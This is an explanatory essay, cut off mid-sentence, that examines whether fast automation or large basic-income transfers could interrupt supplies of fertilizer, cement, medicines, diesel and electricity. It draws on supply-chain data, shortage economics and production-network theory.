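# Could a rapid move to automated production cause shortages of fertilizer, concrete, medicines and fuel?

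## What is the worry, and what counts as a shortage?

Most of what people consume in an industrial economy depends on a handful of heavy industries. Chemical plants turn natural gas into nitrogen fertilizer and make the active substances in medicines. Kilns burn limestone to make the cement that binds concrete, refineries make fuel, and power stations supply electricity to all of them. Each industry is part of a supply chain, the sequence of mines, plants, warehouses and carriers between a raw material and the person who uses the finished good. Artificial intelligence (AI) could let machines take over more of the work in these chains, and people have two separate worries about that changeover.

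How near that changeover is depends on the kind of work. In November 2026, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" matched most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But when Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard for an employee. Physical work was further behind. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), in November the best language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots, although progress had sped up a good deal since September.

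The worry depends on physical work taking longer to automate than cognitive work, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats as possible. Office workers could then lose their pay while a fertilizer plant still needs its operators, fitters and drivers. The office workers would probably turn to the government for income. This raises two questions, which may have different answers. Could the government pay them enough to live on without leading the plant's workers to quit? And could the plant's owners bring in machines quickly without stopping production?

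### Two claims, and what each one assumes

Claim A: a fast switch to automated production could itself interrupt the supply of essential goods.

Claim B, an automation-first argument, is that transfers large enough to live on must wait for automation, because people still do the work that supplies fertilizer, concrete, medicines and fuel. A transfer is money the state pays people without getting work in return.

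Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give one version of claim A in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that when essential institutions rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, failures may happen together instead of staying local, and a failure in logistics could then leave people without goods. They describe how failures might spread but don't estimate how likely this is.

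Claim B belongs to the debate about basic income. The worry behind it appears in Uncharted Territories' *AI*, an essay by Tomas Pueyo, who imagines an economy with nine jobs in ten automated. If the basic income there were $10,000 a month and a nurse earned $3,000, he reasons, too few people might bother to become nurses. His other examples of jobs that still need people include electricians and janitors. Pueyo does not conclude that the cash must wait. He thinks such an economy needs a basic income, that $1,000 a month would still leave people a reason to enter the trades, and that on a free market nurses' wages would rise until newcomers came. Claim B goes further than he does, from a payment that is too large to any payment large enough to live on. For fertilizer and fuel, it also has to put plant operators and tanker drivers in the nurses' position. Written out in steps, the argument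 for claim B runs like this:

1. Modern consumption rests on a few supply chains: fertilizer, concrete, medicines, fuel, and the electricity that runs them.
2. Those chains need people.
3. Generous transfers would make enough of those people leave.
4. The chains break quickly and take a long time to rebuild.

Therefore the state must hold back such transfers until machines can run the chains.

The stakes are high because people depend on a few chains. If garden furniture makers lost their staff, nobody would go hungry. Cash affects output through the staff, so a shortage requires enough of the right people to leave. They must include those who run these particular chains, they must leave in numbers the chains cannot absorb, and employers must fail to keep or replace them, for instance by raising pay. Claim B includes all these conditions, though its short form leaves most of them unstated.

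The worry is that supply chains would fail before anyone could react and then take a long time to repair, which is why the conclusion is "must wait" and not "should proceed carefully". If they failed slowly and recovered quickly, a government could reasonably start paying, watch the plants, and cut the payments at the first sign of trouble.

Claim A depends on two of these premises, that consumption rests on a few chains and that those chains break quickly and recover slowly. It also depends on a weaker form of the premise about people, that at some point in the changeover the departing staff know how to keep the plant running and the machines replacing them do not yet. Claim A does not involve transfers. In claim A workers leave because their employer replaces them, whereas in claim B they leave because they can afford to. Claim A adds the premise that companies would change over so fast,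 and in such similar ways, that trouble at one plant turns up at many plants in the same weeks. This could happen before capable robots exist, because software can take over a plant's ordering, scheduling and dispatch while people still turn the valves.

Another difference is that claim A is about how fast production is automated, while claim B is about how much of it is automated. Growiec and colleagues distinguish an economy where people use AI only as a tool, one where machines fully perform some essential tasks, and one where machines perform them all. Claim B applies until no essential task needs a person. Claim A applies whenever the economy moves from one of these three conditions to another, and the danger increases with the speed of the move.

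The two claims therefore favor different speeds of automation. Someone who fears claim A wants essential industries to automate slowly, while someone who accepts claim B and also wants generous transfers has a reason to want them to automate quickly. A person can hold both claims, but would then have to recommend slow automation and late transfers, which is hard advice to give people who have just lost their jobs.

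"Could" and "must" also set different burdens of proof. One realistic mechanism is enough to show that fast automation could interrupt supply, so the serious dispute over claim A is about how likely, large and long an interruption would be. Claim B, as stated, is easier to refute, because one workable arrangement in which the cash comes first and the goods keep coming would disprove it. That arrangement would not disprove the more modest claim that large transfers ahead of automation risk lost output, and that the risk grows with the size of the payment.

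Two other arguments are easy to confuse with claim B. In the first, from the online essay *Automatic for the people*, the world produces too little to pay everyone a decent basic income without a lot more automation. The essay divides gross world product by population, which gave $10,600 a person when it was written, and subtracts depreciation and research spending to reach about $9,100. The limit there is total output, and nobody quits. In the second, which *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (Nieswandt 2020) attributes to Enste, too many people stop working once they receive a basic income, and the state then cannot fund it. That problem reaches the economy through the public budget, whereas the shortages in claim B come from unfilled jobs at the plant and would happen even if the state had plenty of money.

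### Shortage, price rise, loss of purchasing power

Under both claims, people end up without essential goods, which can happen in three different ways. Economists use the word "shortage" for only one of them, when buyers willing to pay the going price cannot get the good.

Take a farm-supply depot with 100 bags of fertilizer and 120 farmers who each want one. The usual price is $40.

If the price stays at $40 because of a law, a contract or a merchant who doesn't want to annoy regular customers, all 120 farmers are willing to pay it but only 100 get a bag. The result is a shortage of 20 bags.

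If the merchant lets the price move, it rises to, say, $60, where only 100 farmers still want to buy. The other twenty drop out, some because a bag is not worth $60 to them and some because they do not have $60. The price has risen, but there is no shortage, because everyone who will pay the going price gets a bag.

Now suppose the price is back at $40, but 20 of the farmers have lost the off-farm jobs that paid for their supplies. They want a bag as much as before but can't afford one. The other 100 farmers buy the 100 bags. No queue forms and the price doesn't change, so a visitor to the depot would notice nothing. This is a loss of purchasing power, in which the goods exist but some people can no longer afford them.

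In each case 20 farmers go without, but giving them cash has different effects. If the price can't rise above $40, cash doesn't help, because they already had the money and there are still only 100 bags. If the price can rise, they bid it above $60, and perhaps a different 20 drop out. If they had lost their jobs, the cash puts them back in the market, and the outcome depends on the merchant's supplier. If the supplier can send 20 more bags at about $40, everyone gets one. Otherwise, the depot has 120 paying customers for 100 bags, which leads to either a queue or a higher price.

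Layoffs alone reduce purchasing power, which is the usual reason for proposing cash transfers. Claims A and B instead concern the number of bags produced. According to these claims, a botched changeover or an exodus of staff would cut output from 100 bags to 80 or 50, and cash could not replace the missing bags.

A stuck price is the standard textbook case of a shortage. Macmillan's *Why Does the Market Price Rise If It Is Below the Equilibrium Price?* uses natural gas as an example. The equilibrium price, at which buyers want as much as sellers offer, is $3. At $2.75, buyers want 11.5 trillion BTUs (a unit of heat) and sellers offer 9.1 trillion, so the shortage is 2.4 trillion. Normally the price would rise and close the gap, so a lasting shortage usually requires something that holds the price down.

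A shortage can also arise when buyers need a good by a certain date and demand exceeds supply as that date approaches, as with the Christmas toy of the year. This is one of the economist Robert Goldfarb's six categories of shortage, discussed in Conversable Economist's *increasing your supply of shortages* (2013). Fertilizer also has to arrive on time, because a bag delivered after the spreading season is of little use to that year's crop, however cheap it is.

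Economic Futures' *Scarcity vs Shortages*, a university teaching page, describes scarcity as the permanent mismatch between finite resources and limitless wants, and a shortage as a temporary state of a market at a particular price. Concrete is always scarce in this sense, even when there is no shortage of it.

People often use "shortage" more loosely than this, and some dislike the economists' usage. In July 2022 a reader named Tom West, commenting on Econlib's *shortages of dijon mustard and supply chains*, objected that most people mean by a shortage any fall in availability that makes life worse. He imagined the sarcastic reply that there was no food shortage in the Irish famine, only people "unwilling to pay the price demanded for food". He is right that harm can occur without a shortage in the economists' sense, since a family that cannot afford bread is as hungry as one that finds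 the shelf empty. The narrow meaning is still worth keeping because the remedies differ, as the depot shows, and because claim B in particular sounds much stronger if every price rise counts as goods running out.

The same distinction applies to staff. A plant has a labour shortage if it cannot fill a post at the going wage. If it fills the post by paying more, its wage bill rises, and it may pass the increase on to customers through higher prices. A generous transfer could cause either outcome, but only the unfilled post reduces the amount of product on sale.

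### Transfers and universal basic income

Pensions, child benefit, unemployment pay and disability benefit are all transfers. A universal basic income (UBI) is a transfer that regularly pays everyone the same amount, with no conditions. Growiec and colleagues define it similarly, as a regular, unconditional transfer to all members of a society.

Nieswandt uses a stricter definition, in which the payment must be unconditional, regular and enough to cover the recipient's basic needs. A smaller payment is a top-up to other income, although some authors call it a "partial" basic income. A definition can reasonably leave out sufficiency, but claim B depends on the payment being sufficient. A payment of $50 a month to everyone would be universal, regular and unconditional, but it would not lead refinery workers to resign.

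The sum that counts as sufficient also varies. Nieswandt notes that writers disagree about whether basic needs means bare survival or some minimum quality of life, and prices matter as much as needs. In the largely automated economy that Pueyo imagines, a full lunch might cost $1 and a cheap apartment $200 a month, so $1,000 a month would be plenty. As machines made things cheaper, people would need less money to live without a job, so claim B would start to apply at a lower sum.

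The word "regular" rules out one-off grants. Nieswandt uses the name universal basic capital for a lump sum that everyone receives on reaching adulthood. Growiec and colleagues use the same name for a scheme in which each person holds a right to a share of the income from capital.

A universal basic income (UBI) also goes to people with jobs, which matters for the premise that transfers would draw workers away. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that automate, includes a UBI that is the same for employed and displaced workers, as well as wage insurance and severance pay that go to the displaced. Leaving aside the taxes that pay for each scheme, a plant operator who earns $3,000 a month and receives a UBI of $1,000 has $4,000 if he stays and $1,000 if he quits, so he still gains $3,000 by staying. Under a guaranteed minimum income of $1,000, the state only tops up people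 who fall below that line. He then has $3,000 if he stays and $1,000 if he quits, so he gains $2,000 by staying. If wage insurance covers only people whose employers have let them go, he receives nothing from it if he quits.

The UBI doesn't change how much the operator gains by working, but it makes him richer, which may lead him to work less. The guaranteed minimum reduces that gain and gives him nothing while he stays in the job. Anyone who claims that transfers would leave the plants without workers needs to specify which transfer and how large.

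## How much of daily life depends on fertilizer, concrete, medicines, fuel and electricity?

Claims A and B share the premise that modern consumption rests on a few supply chains. The best-known case for a similar premise comes from Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who has long written about energy and materials. In *How the World Really Works* (2022), he calls ammonia, cement, steel and plastics the four pillars of modern civilization. He chose them because the world uses them in enormous quantities, nothing could replace them at that scale any time soon, and producers make them mostly with fossil fuels. According to Stanford University slides on the chapter, the world made 1.8 billion tons of steel, 370 million tons of plastics and 150 million tons of ammonia in 2019. Making these materials and cement took 17% of the world's primary energy (energy before it is converted into power or motion)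 and produced 25% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

Smil's list only partly matches the one in claims A and B. It adds steel and plastics, which are used in the other supply chains, for instance in reinforcing bars and syringes. It leaves out fuel and electricity, which are energy rather than materials, and medicines, which weigh almost nothing. A year's supply of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine for 100 million people, at a typical 100 micrograms a day, weighs less than four tonnes. Tonnage is a rough guide to how hard a material would be to replace, but not to how soon people would miss it. Someone with type 1 diabetes would notice a lack of insulin within a day or so, but might not notice a lack of cement for years.

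### Fertilizer

The three main nutrients crops need are nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but in a form that most plants can't use. Farmers used to get it from manure and legumes such as peas and clover, whose root bacteria can capture it. Now about half of crops' nitrogen comes from ammonia factories, most of which run on natural gas.

An ammonia plant first reacts natural gas, which is mostly methane, with steam over a hot catalyst to make hydrogen and carbon dioxide (CH₄ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + 4H₂). It then combines the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air, over an iron catalyst at high pressure, to make ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). This second step is the Haber–Bosch process, which Fritz Haber patented in 1908 and Carl Bosch scaled up. Some farmers inject ammonia straight into the soil, but it is a toxic gas that needs pressurized tanks. Many producers therefore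 react it with the carbon dioxide left over from making the hydrogen to make urea (2NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O), a solid that ordinary trucks and ships can carry.

The gas in this chain is both a source of heat and a feedstock, a raw material that a chemical plant turns into its product. A boiler can often switch fuels, but an ammonia plant would need new equipment for making hydrogen to do so. Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*, by Paolo Gabrielli and Lorenzo Rosa, puts gas at about 70% of the world's ammonia feedstock and coal at 26%. Chinese plants use much of that coal.

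World ammonia output in 2025 was about 160 million tonnes, counted as nitrogen, according to the US Geological Survey's summary *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026). China made 31% of it, and China, Russia, India and the United States together made 58%. The Gulf states supplied 36% of the world's urea exports and 29% of its ammonia exports in 2023–25, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. US ammonia producers ended 2025 with only 440,000 tonnes on hand, enough for about 11 days of national use, though dealers and farmers hold more, much of it as urea and other finished products.

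Phosphate fertilizer starts with phosphate rock and sulfur. Refineries and gas-processing plants have to remove sulfur from oil and gas anyway, and they sell what they recover. Acid plants burn the sulfur and turn the fumes into sulfuric acid. Fertilizer makers use the acid to dissolve phosphate rock, which gives phosphoric acid, and then add ammonia to make the two common products, diammonium phosphate and monoammonium phosphate.

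At the end of 2025, US phosphate rock producers held enough to cover about five months of national use (Jasinski 2026, *Phosphate Rock*), while US sulfur producers held about five days' worth (Saloum 2026, *Sulfur*). Fertilizer makers can't do much with the rock without sulfuric acid, so the usable buffer is closer to the sulfur figure plus whatever acid and finished fertilizer is in storage. China mined 44% of the world's 250 million tonnes of phosphate rock in 2025, and Morocco mined 14%. Sulfur production, at 84 million tonnes, was more spread out, with China at 23%, but the Gulf supplies 44% of internationally traded sulfur according to Processing Magazine (2026), and close to half according to IFPRI.

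Sulfur supply is also vulnerable because higher prices barely increase output. Refiners produce sulfur as a byproduct and decide how much crude to process based on the fuel market. The average US price of sulfur rose from $46 a tonne in 2024 to $180 in 2025, while world output rose only from 83.9 million tonnes to 84 million.

Potash, the source of potassium, is simpler to produce. Miners dig up a salt or dissolve it underground, then purify it. Canada is the largest producer, and the Gulf matters little to the supply.

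### Concrete

Concrete is sand and gravel held together by cement and water. To make cement, a plant heats crushed limestone with clay or similar minerals to around 1,450°C in a rotating kiln. The limestone gives off carbon dioxide, and what remains fuses into hard lumps called clinker. Mills grind the clinker to powder with a little gypsum. According to USGS's *Cement Statistics and Information*, producers increasingly blend in other materials, such as fly ash from coal-fired power stations or slag from steelworks.

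Cement starts to react when mixed with water, so crews usually have to place ordinary concrete within about two hours. Many US specifications long set the limit at ninety minutes, although chemical additives can extend it. Suppliers can't stockpile wet concrete, so they have to keep reserves of cement, clinker and gravel instead. In the United States, 70 to 75% of cement sales go to ready-mixed concrete producers, which deliver wet concrete in drum trucks, according to Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*. US plants and terminals held about 27 days' supply of cement at the end of 2025.

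The world made about 3.8 billion tonnes of cement in 2025, 45% of it in China and 12% in India. Few countries depend on China for cement, because it is heavy and cheap and most of it is used near where it is made. Global Cement (2026) counts 141 countries and territories with plants that make their own clinker. Han (2026), in *New data insights*, puts world capacity at over 6.1 billion tonnes a year, so the industry used roughly 62% of its capacity in 2025. Some of the idle capacity is old or in the wrong place, but cement still has the most spare capacity of the five supply chains.

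### Medicines

Making a medicine involves more producers than making a bag of cement. Chemical firms make precursors, often from petroleum, or grow them in fermentation tanks. Other firms turn these into the active pharmaceutical ingredient (API), the substance that produces the medicine's effect. A third set of factories mixes the API with fillers and makes the finished tablets, capsules or sterile vials.

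Amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, starts as penicillin, which mold makes from sugar in a fermentation tank. A chemical plant then cuts off one end of the penicillin molecule, leaving a core known as 6-APA, and attaches a different end to make amoxicillin. A finishing plant, maybe on another continent, fills the capsules. China makes most of the world's 6-APA, so capsules from factories in several countries can depend on the same few Chinese plants. More generally, India and China together make much of the active ingredients for cheap generic drugs.

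No single number usefully measures the world's output of medicines. Sales run to well over $1.5 trillion a year, but a drug's price is a poor guide to how many people need it or how many factories can make it. Stocks vary by product, but wholesalers commonly hold around a month's supply, hospitals hold less, and manufacturers hold some additional stock. Sterile injectables tend to be the most prone to shortages, because few plants can make them and many of the drugs have short shelf lives.

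### Diesel and electricity

Refineries heat crude oil, separate it by boiling point, and break some of the heavier parts into lighter fuels. They then treat the diesel with hydrogen to remove sulfur, much of which is used to make fertilizer. In 2025 the world used a little over 100 million barrels of oil a day, and diesel and similar fuels made up more than a quarter of that. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia pump about 40% of the world's oil.

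Oil has the largest deliberate reserve of any of these supply chains. Importing countries in the International Energy Agency have agreed to hold stocks equal to 90 days of their net imports, although much of that is crude, which must be refined before tractors can use it. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimate that the diesel stored above ground worldwide amounts to 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent. That would last five or six weeks at normal rates of use.

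The world generated roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about a third of it in China, and used nearly all of it at the moment of generation. Grid operators have to match supply to demand second by second, and large batteries typically cover only a few hours. The main reserves are coal piles at power stations, which may last weeks or months, and water behind dams. Gas-fired stations mostly burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. There is no world market for electricity, so a country whose grid fails can import only what its cables to neighboring countries can carry.

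### How many people does synthetic nitrogen feed?

Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer feeds about half of humanity. Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and Food Production*, reached a slightly lower figure using two methods.

Smil estimates that synthetic fertilizer supplied about 40% of the nitrogen in the protein people ate in the mid-1990s. The world's cropland then received about 170 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from all sources, and 78 million tonnes of that, or 46%, was synthetic. (Smil gives a range of 44 to 51% because the contributions of bacteria and manure are hard to measure.) Crops supply about 85% of the nitrogen in the protein people eat, directly or as animal feed, and the rest comes from pasture and fish. Multiplying 46% by 85% gives 39%.

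The other method starts from land. In 1900, with almost no synthetic fertilizer, farmers fed 1,625 million people from about 850 million hectares. The same yields on the 1,500 million hectares farmed in the 1990s would have fed about 2,900 million people, or 3,200 million with grazing and fisheries. That was roughly half of the world's population at the time, and they would have had to eat the mostly vegetarian diet of 1900. On 1990s diets, the total would have been only 2,400 million people, or 40%.

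Both calculations produce a figure of 40%, but in the nitrogen calculation it is the share that depends on synthetic ammonia, while in the land calculation it is the share that could do without it. The land calculation implies a much greater dependence, partly because it assumes farming methods from 1900 and so counts the gains from better seeds, irrigation and tractors as gains from fertilizer.

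*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that synthetic nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. To account for other improvements in farming, it assumes that these alone would have raised productivity 20% between 1950 and 2000, and the estimates depend on that assumption.

Most of the more recent charts add no new evidence. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) holds the Erisman share at 48% for every year after 2008, so the number of people fed rises only because the population does. The one newer calculation, by Rosa and Gabrielli, works country by country from how much nitrogen reaches the crop, how much food people waste and how much protein they eat. It estimates that synthetic fertilizer fed 3.8 billion people in 2019, again about half the population. Our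 World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) reports that the estimates converge on 40 to 50%, which seems about right.

All of these estimates describe a world that never had the Haber–Bosch process or that lost it permanently. They are not forecasts of what would happen if a third of the ammonia plants stopped for two months, though people arguing about supply shocks often quote them as if they were.

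### One person's food for a year

Farmers used 107 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2019. For a world population of about 7.7 billion, that is only 14 kilograms per person, the amount of nitrogen in a 30-kilogram sack of urea.

Fixing a kilogram of nitrogen takes at least 32 megajoules of energy, according to Erisman et al. Fourteen kilograms therefore takes at least about 450 megajoules, the energy in about 12 cubic meters of natural gas. A gas-heated house can burn that much on one cold day. Average plants use more energy than this minimum, so a plant that runs on gas needs at least 12 cubic meters. Some plants use coal instead.

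Farms worldwide used 111 million tonnes of oil products in 2018, most of it diesel. That is about 15 kilograms, or 17 liters, per person, perhaps a third of a car's tank. The figure covers tractors, harvesters and pumps, but not the trucks, ships, food factories and refrigerators between the farm and the kitchen, which use a good deal more energy.

Gabrielli and Rosa estimate that only about 20% of the nitrogen ends up feeding people, because rain washes some out of the soil, some escapes as gas, and people and animals waste some of the food. So a bit under 3 of the 14 kilograms reach people. Someone who eats 84 grams of protein a day, the global median, takes in about 5 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so a little over half of it is synthetic. This agrees with the headline estimate, which is expected because both rest on much the same data.

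At the average US price in 2025, $450 a short ton, the ammonia used to grow one person's food for a year cost about $8. Losing it would do more than $8 worth of harm, because farmers cannot easily replace the nitrogen it supplies.

### What happens to harvests without the inputs

Sri Lanka came close to testing what happens when a country goes without synthetic fertilizer. In the spring of 2021 its government, which was short of foreign currency and had promised a move to organic farming, banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides. The rice crop of mid-2021 largely held up because farmers and dealers still had stock. The government dropped the ban in November, too late for the main crop, which farmers had planted with little or no fertilizer. That harvest, in early 2022, was more than a third smaller than the one before. Tea output for 2022 fell by about a sixth, and the country,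 which had grown roughly all the rice it needed, had to import it.

The ban did not cause all of this. The previous harvest had been unusually large, and during 2022 the country also ran out of money for fuel, which hurt that year's second crop. But the main crop was already growing before the fuel crisis became severe, so most of its loss probably came from the missing fertilizer and pesticides. The buffer lasted one season, after which the loss came all at once.

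The world faced a milder disruption in 2022, when fertilizer prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Farmers bought less, but average global yields didn't fall, according to IFPRI. One reason is that some nutrients stay in the soil for several years. Another is that farmers facing high prices can cut back where fertilizer matters least, which a ban doesn't allow. Crop prices were also high in 2022, so fertilizer was still worth buying.

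Evidence on the extreme case comes only from models. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat, after a disaster that takes down electrical grids worldwide. That disaster could be a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack or a very deadly pandemic. The researchers divided the world's farmland into small grid cells and fitted a statistical model of each crop's yield to the nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil in each cell. They then used the model to predict yields with only the industrial inputs that would be left after the disaster.

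In the first year farmers still have stored diesel, but electric irrigation pumps have stopped and fertilizer is down to about a tenth of normal. From the second year they have no machinery, synthetic fertilizer or pesticides, and their only fertilizer is manure from their draft cattle.

| Crop | Yield loss, first year | Yield loss, from second year |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
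| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Africa loses the least, about 26% on average across the two phases, because many of its farmers now use few industrial inputs. North America and Oceania lose almost half once the stocks run out, and some regions lose up to 75%.

There are reasons to think the true losses would be larger. The model leaves out improved crop varieties, which farmers in poorer regions may not be able to keep buying, and the researchers say this probably makes their estimate too low. It also compares places that have farmed without tractors for generations with places that use them, but an Iowa farmer who suddenly lost his tractor would have neither the oxen nor the skills to farm without it. And it assumes that transport keeps delivering inputs and distributing food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up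 study, found that most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their food imports in the same scenario.

However, a 48% loss of corn need not mean a 48% loss of food, because people could eat the large part of the corn and soybean crop that now goes to animals. For claims A and B, the scenario is mainly useful as an outer limit. It removes everything, everywhere, for years, and farmers in the model still harvest more than half of what they do now. A clumsy changeover to automation or a wave of resignations is unlikely to cause a disruption anywhere near that large.

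### How the chains feed each other

The word "chain" suggests separate lines, but they cross in many places, and natural gas, oil and electricity enter nearly all of them.

| Product | Natural gas | Oil | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | Hydrogen and heat | Trucks, barges, spreaders | Pumps and compressors |
| Phosphate fertilizer | Via the added ammonia | Sulfur, mining machines | Rock mills and pumps |
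| Concrete | Kiln fuel in some plants | Kiln fuel, quarry machines, mixer trucks | Grinding rock and clinker |
| Medicines | Heat and steam | Solvents, precursors, delivery | Fermenters, clean rooms, cold storage |
| Diesel | Hydrogen to remove sulfur | Crude oil | Refinery pumps, pipelines, filling stations |
| Electricity | Fuel for power stations | Coal trains, backup generators | Power to restart after a blackout |

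Some of these products depend on each other. Refineries use hydrogen, usually made from natural gas, to remove sulfur from diesel. The sulfur is turned into sulfuric acid, which is used to make phosphate fertilizer, and farmers spread the fertilizer with tractors that run on diesel. If refineries cut their output, diesel and sulfur both become scarce, as happened in 2026 when Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas and electricity supplies also depend on each other, since many power stations burn gas and many gas fields and pipelines use electric equipment.

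It is hard to count how many people depend on other countries for fertilizer, because a country can make its own and still rely on imported gas to do it, as India often does with urea. According to Gabrielli and Rosa, 1.07 billion people in 2019 ate food that relied on imported fertilizer, and another 710 million ate food that relied on fertilizer made at home from imported gas. *Low-carbon ammonia production is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture* (Mingolla and Rosa, 2025) uses about the same total, 1.8 billion.

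Producers can shift a dependence from one input to another more easily than they can remove it. Some ammonia plants already get their hydrogen by splitting water with electricity instead of from gas. Gabrielli and Rosa calculate that making all the world's ammonia this way would raise the electricity used from 48 terawatt-hours a year to about 1,200, or 5% of the world's electricity in 2019. Food would then depend less on gas fields and more on the grid, which has the smallest buffer of these supply chains.

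### Where the dependence is weaker than it looks

Fertilizer is essential, but much of the world's supply isn't needed to prevent hunger. Smil estimated in 2002 that rich countries could cut their nitrogen use by half or even two-thirds and still feed themselves adequately if they ate less meat and exported less. He noted that about a third of the nitrogen in the US harvest was exported.

Some countries also waste more nitrogen than others. By Gabrielli and Rosa's figures, the United States feeds 480 million people with 12 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, or 25 kilograms for each person fed. The figure is 29 kilograms in India and 51 in China. Diets and crops explain part of the gap, but a good share of China's nitrogen probably adds little to harvests, and farmers can learn to use less. American corn growers harvested 42 kilograms of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen in 1980 and 57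 in 2000. Reason's *Civilization Runs on Ammonia, Plastic, Steel, and Cement—for Now*, a review of Smil's book, adds that cutting food waste, eating somewhat less meat and ending biofuels would go far toward feeding a larger population.

A cut in world fertilizer supply falls on the farmers with the least money, rather than on the fields with the most nitrogen, which could more easily do with less. Farmers in Africa use an average of 18 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare, so they have little to spare, yet their use fell by a quarter when prices jumped in 2022. No law stopped them from buying it, but many could no longer afford as much, which is not a shortage in the strict sense.

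Concrete is easier to do without for a while, because existing buildings, roads and dams would remain usable if deliveries stopped. Construction firms would lose money and builders would lose work, but most projects can wait a few months. Repairs to a cracked dam or a water main can't wait, but they need only a small part of normal output, and builders can use steel, brick, wood or asphalt for some jobs. A cement shortage would probably have to last a year or more before household consumption fell much, and housing would likely be affected first.

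Fuel is somewhere in between. Farms use around 2 to 3% of the world's oil, so a government that gave them priority could keep tractors running through a severe cut in supply. The 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage would cover more than a year of farm use if nobody else used it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* makes that assumption for the first year, but diesel would also be needed elsewhere, including for the trucks that carry food. Rationing would help a lot, but only if the authorities set it up before stocks run out.

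Stored food is also a buffer. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), a case study of the United States, notes that the country stores much more food per person than most others, which would give it time to scale up alternative foods if farming failed completely. Part of that store is grain meant for animals. Countries that import most of their grain and store little of it would have far less time.

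Medicines and electricity are harder to cut back on or replace. Doctors can often switch a patient to a similar drug, and many prescriptions could wait, but insulin and certain cancer drugs have few substitutes, and delaying them harms patients. Households and firms can cut their power use a lot if they get some warning, but blackouts usually come without any, and hospitals and waterworks then rely on diesel generators.

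## Why can losing a cheap input stop so much production?

The ammonia needed to grow a year's food for one person costs $8. Diesel, electricity and most generic drugs are also cheap compared with the harm from losing them. Claims A and B both depend on this gap between an input's price and the value of what stops without it. If losing a week's fertilizer cost society only the price of that fertilizer, a bad changeover or a wave of resignations at the plants would be a nuisance. Economists disagree about how large the gap is, often because they are considering different lengths of time.

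### Hulten's theorem and the blackout

Standard theory starts from a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In competitive markets, a small fall in one industry's efficiency lowers total output by the percentage fall times the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). If oil producers get 1% less oil from the same workers and equipment, and oil sales equal 2% of GDP, then GDP falls by 0.02%. The loss is the same however many industries use oil and however hard it is to replace. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, calls this result "deceptively simple".

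When a few barrels of oil go missing in a competitive market, the economy loses about what those barrels would have sold for. The price of a barrel equals what the last barrel sold is worth to its buyer, so the buyers who drop out are the ones who valued the oil at little more than its price. If oil companies instead hire people away from other industries to make up the difference, the economy loses whatever those people were making, which is also worth about the price of the missing oil.

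Elliott and Jackson (2025) give a small example in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. A raw material accounts for a fifth of all spending, and its producers become 10% less productive. Workers move from other jobs to make up most of the shortfall, and total output falls by 2.2%, close to the 2% (a fifth of 10%) that follows from the theorem.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made fun of this way of thinking in a speech that asked the audience to imagine losing 80% of the electricity for a few months (Summers 2013). He predicted that some economists would say the loss couldn't exceed 3% of the economy, because electricity was only 4% of it (80% of 4% is 3.2%). Everyone else would see that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy".

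He was using the blackout as an analogy for a financial crisis, and said he would expect a lot of catching up once the power came back, as factories refilled their inventories. A cement plant that loses a month of production can run harder later, but a farmer who misses the season for spreading fertilizer can't catch up, and neither can a patient who misses a course of chemotherapy.

Summers is right about the blackout, and Hulten's theorem is also correct. The theorem covers small changes in an economy that has had time to move workers and find other suppliers. A blackout is large and sudden, and its size and suddenness each add to the damage.

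### Before anyone has time to adjust

Elliott and Jackson model the short run after a sudden disruption, when firms can't find new suppliers, change their methods or hire, and contracts keep prices fixed. In their model, a supplier who runs short cuts every customer's order by the same percentage. At the farm-supply depot with 100 bags for 120 farmers, each farmer would get five-sixths of a bag at the old price.

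The shortage then spreads from each plant to its customers. Suppose sulfur deliveries fall by 10%. Sulfuric acid plants can run at only 90%, even though they have everything else they need. Phosphate fertilizer plants get 90% of their acid, so they also run at 90%, however much rock and ammonia they have. The calculation cuts each plant's output by the same percentage as its scarcest input, then moves on to that plant's customers, until nothing more changes. Workers at the affected plants sit idle, and the other inputs they would have used pile up or go to waste. If the chain loops back on itself, as when gas fields need electricity and power stations need gas, the cut can return to where it began and get deeper.

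From this Elliott and Jackson prove a ceiling on the loss:

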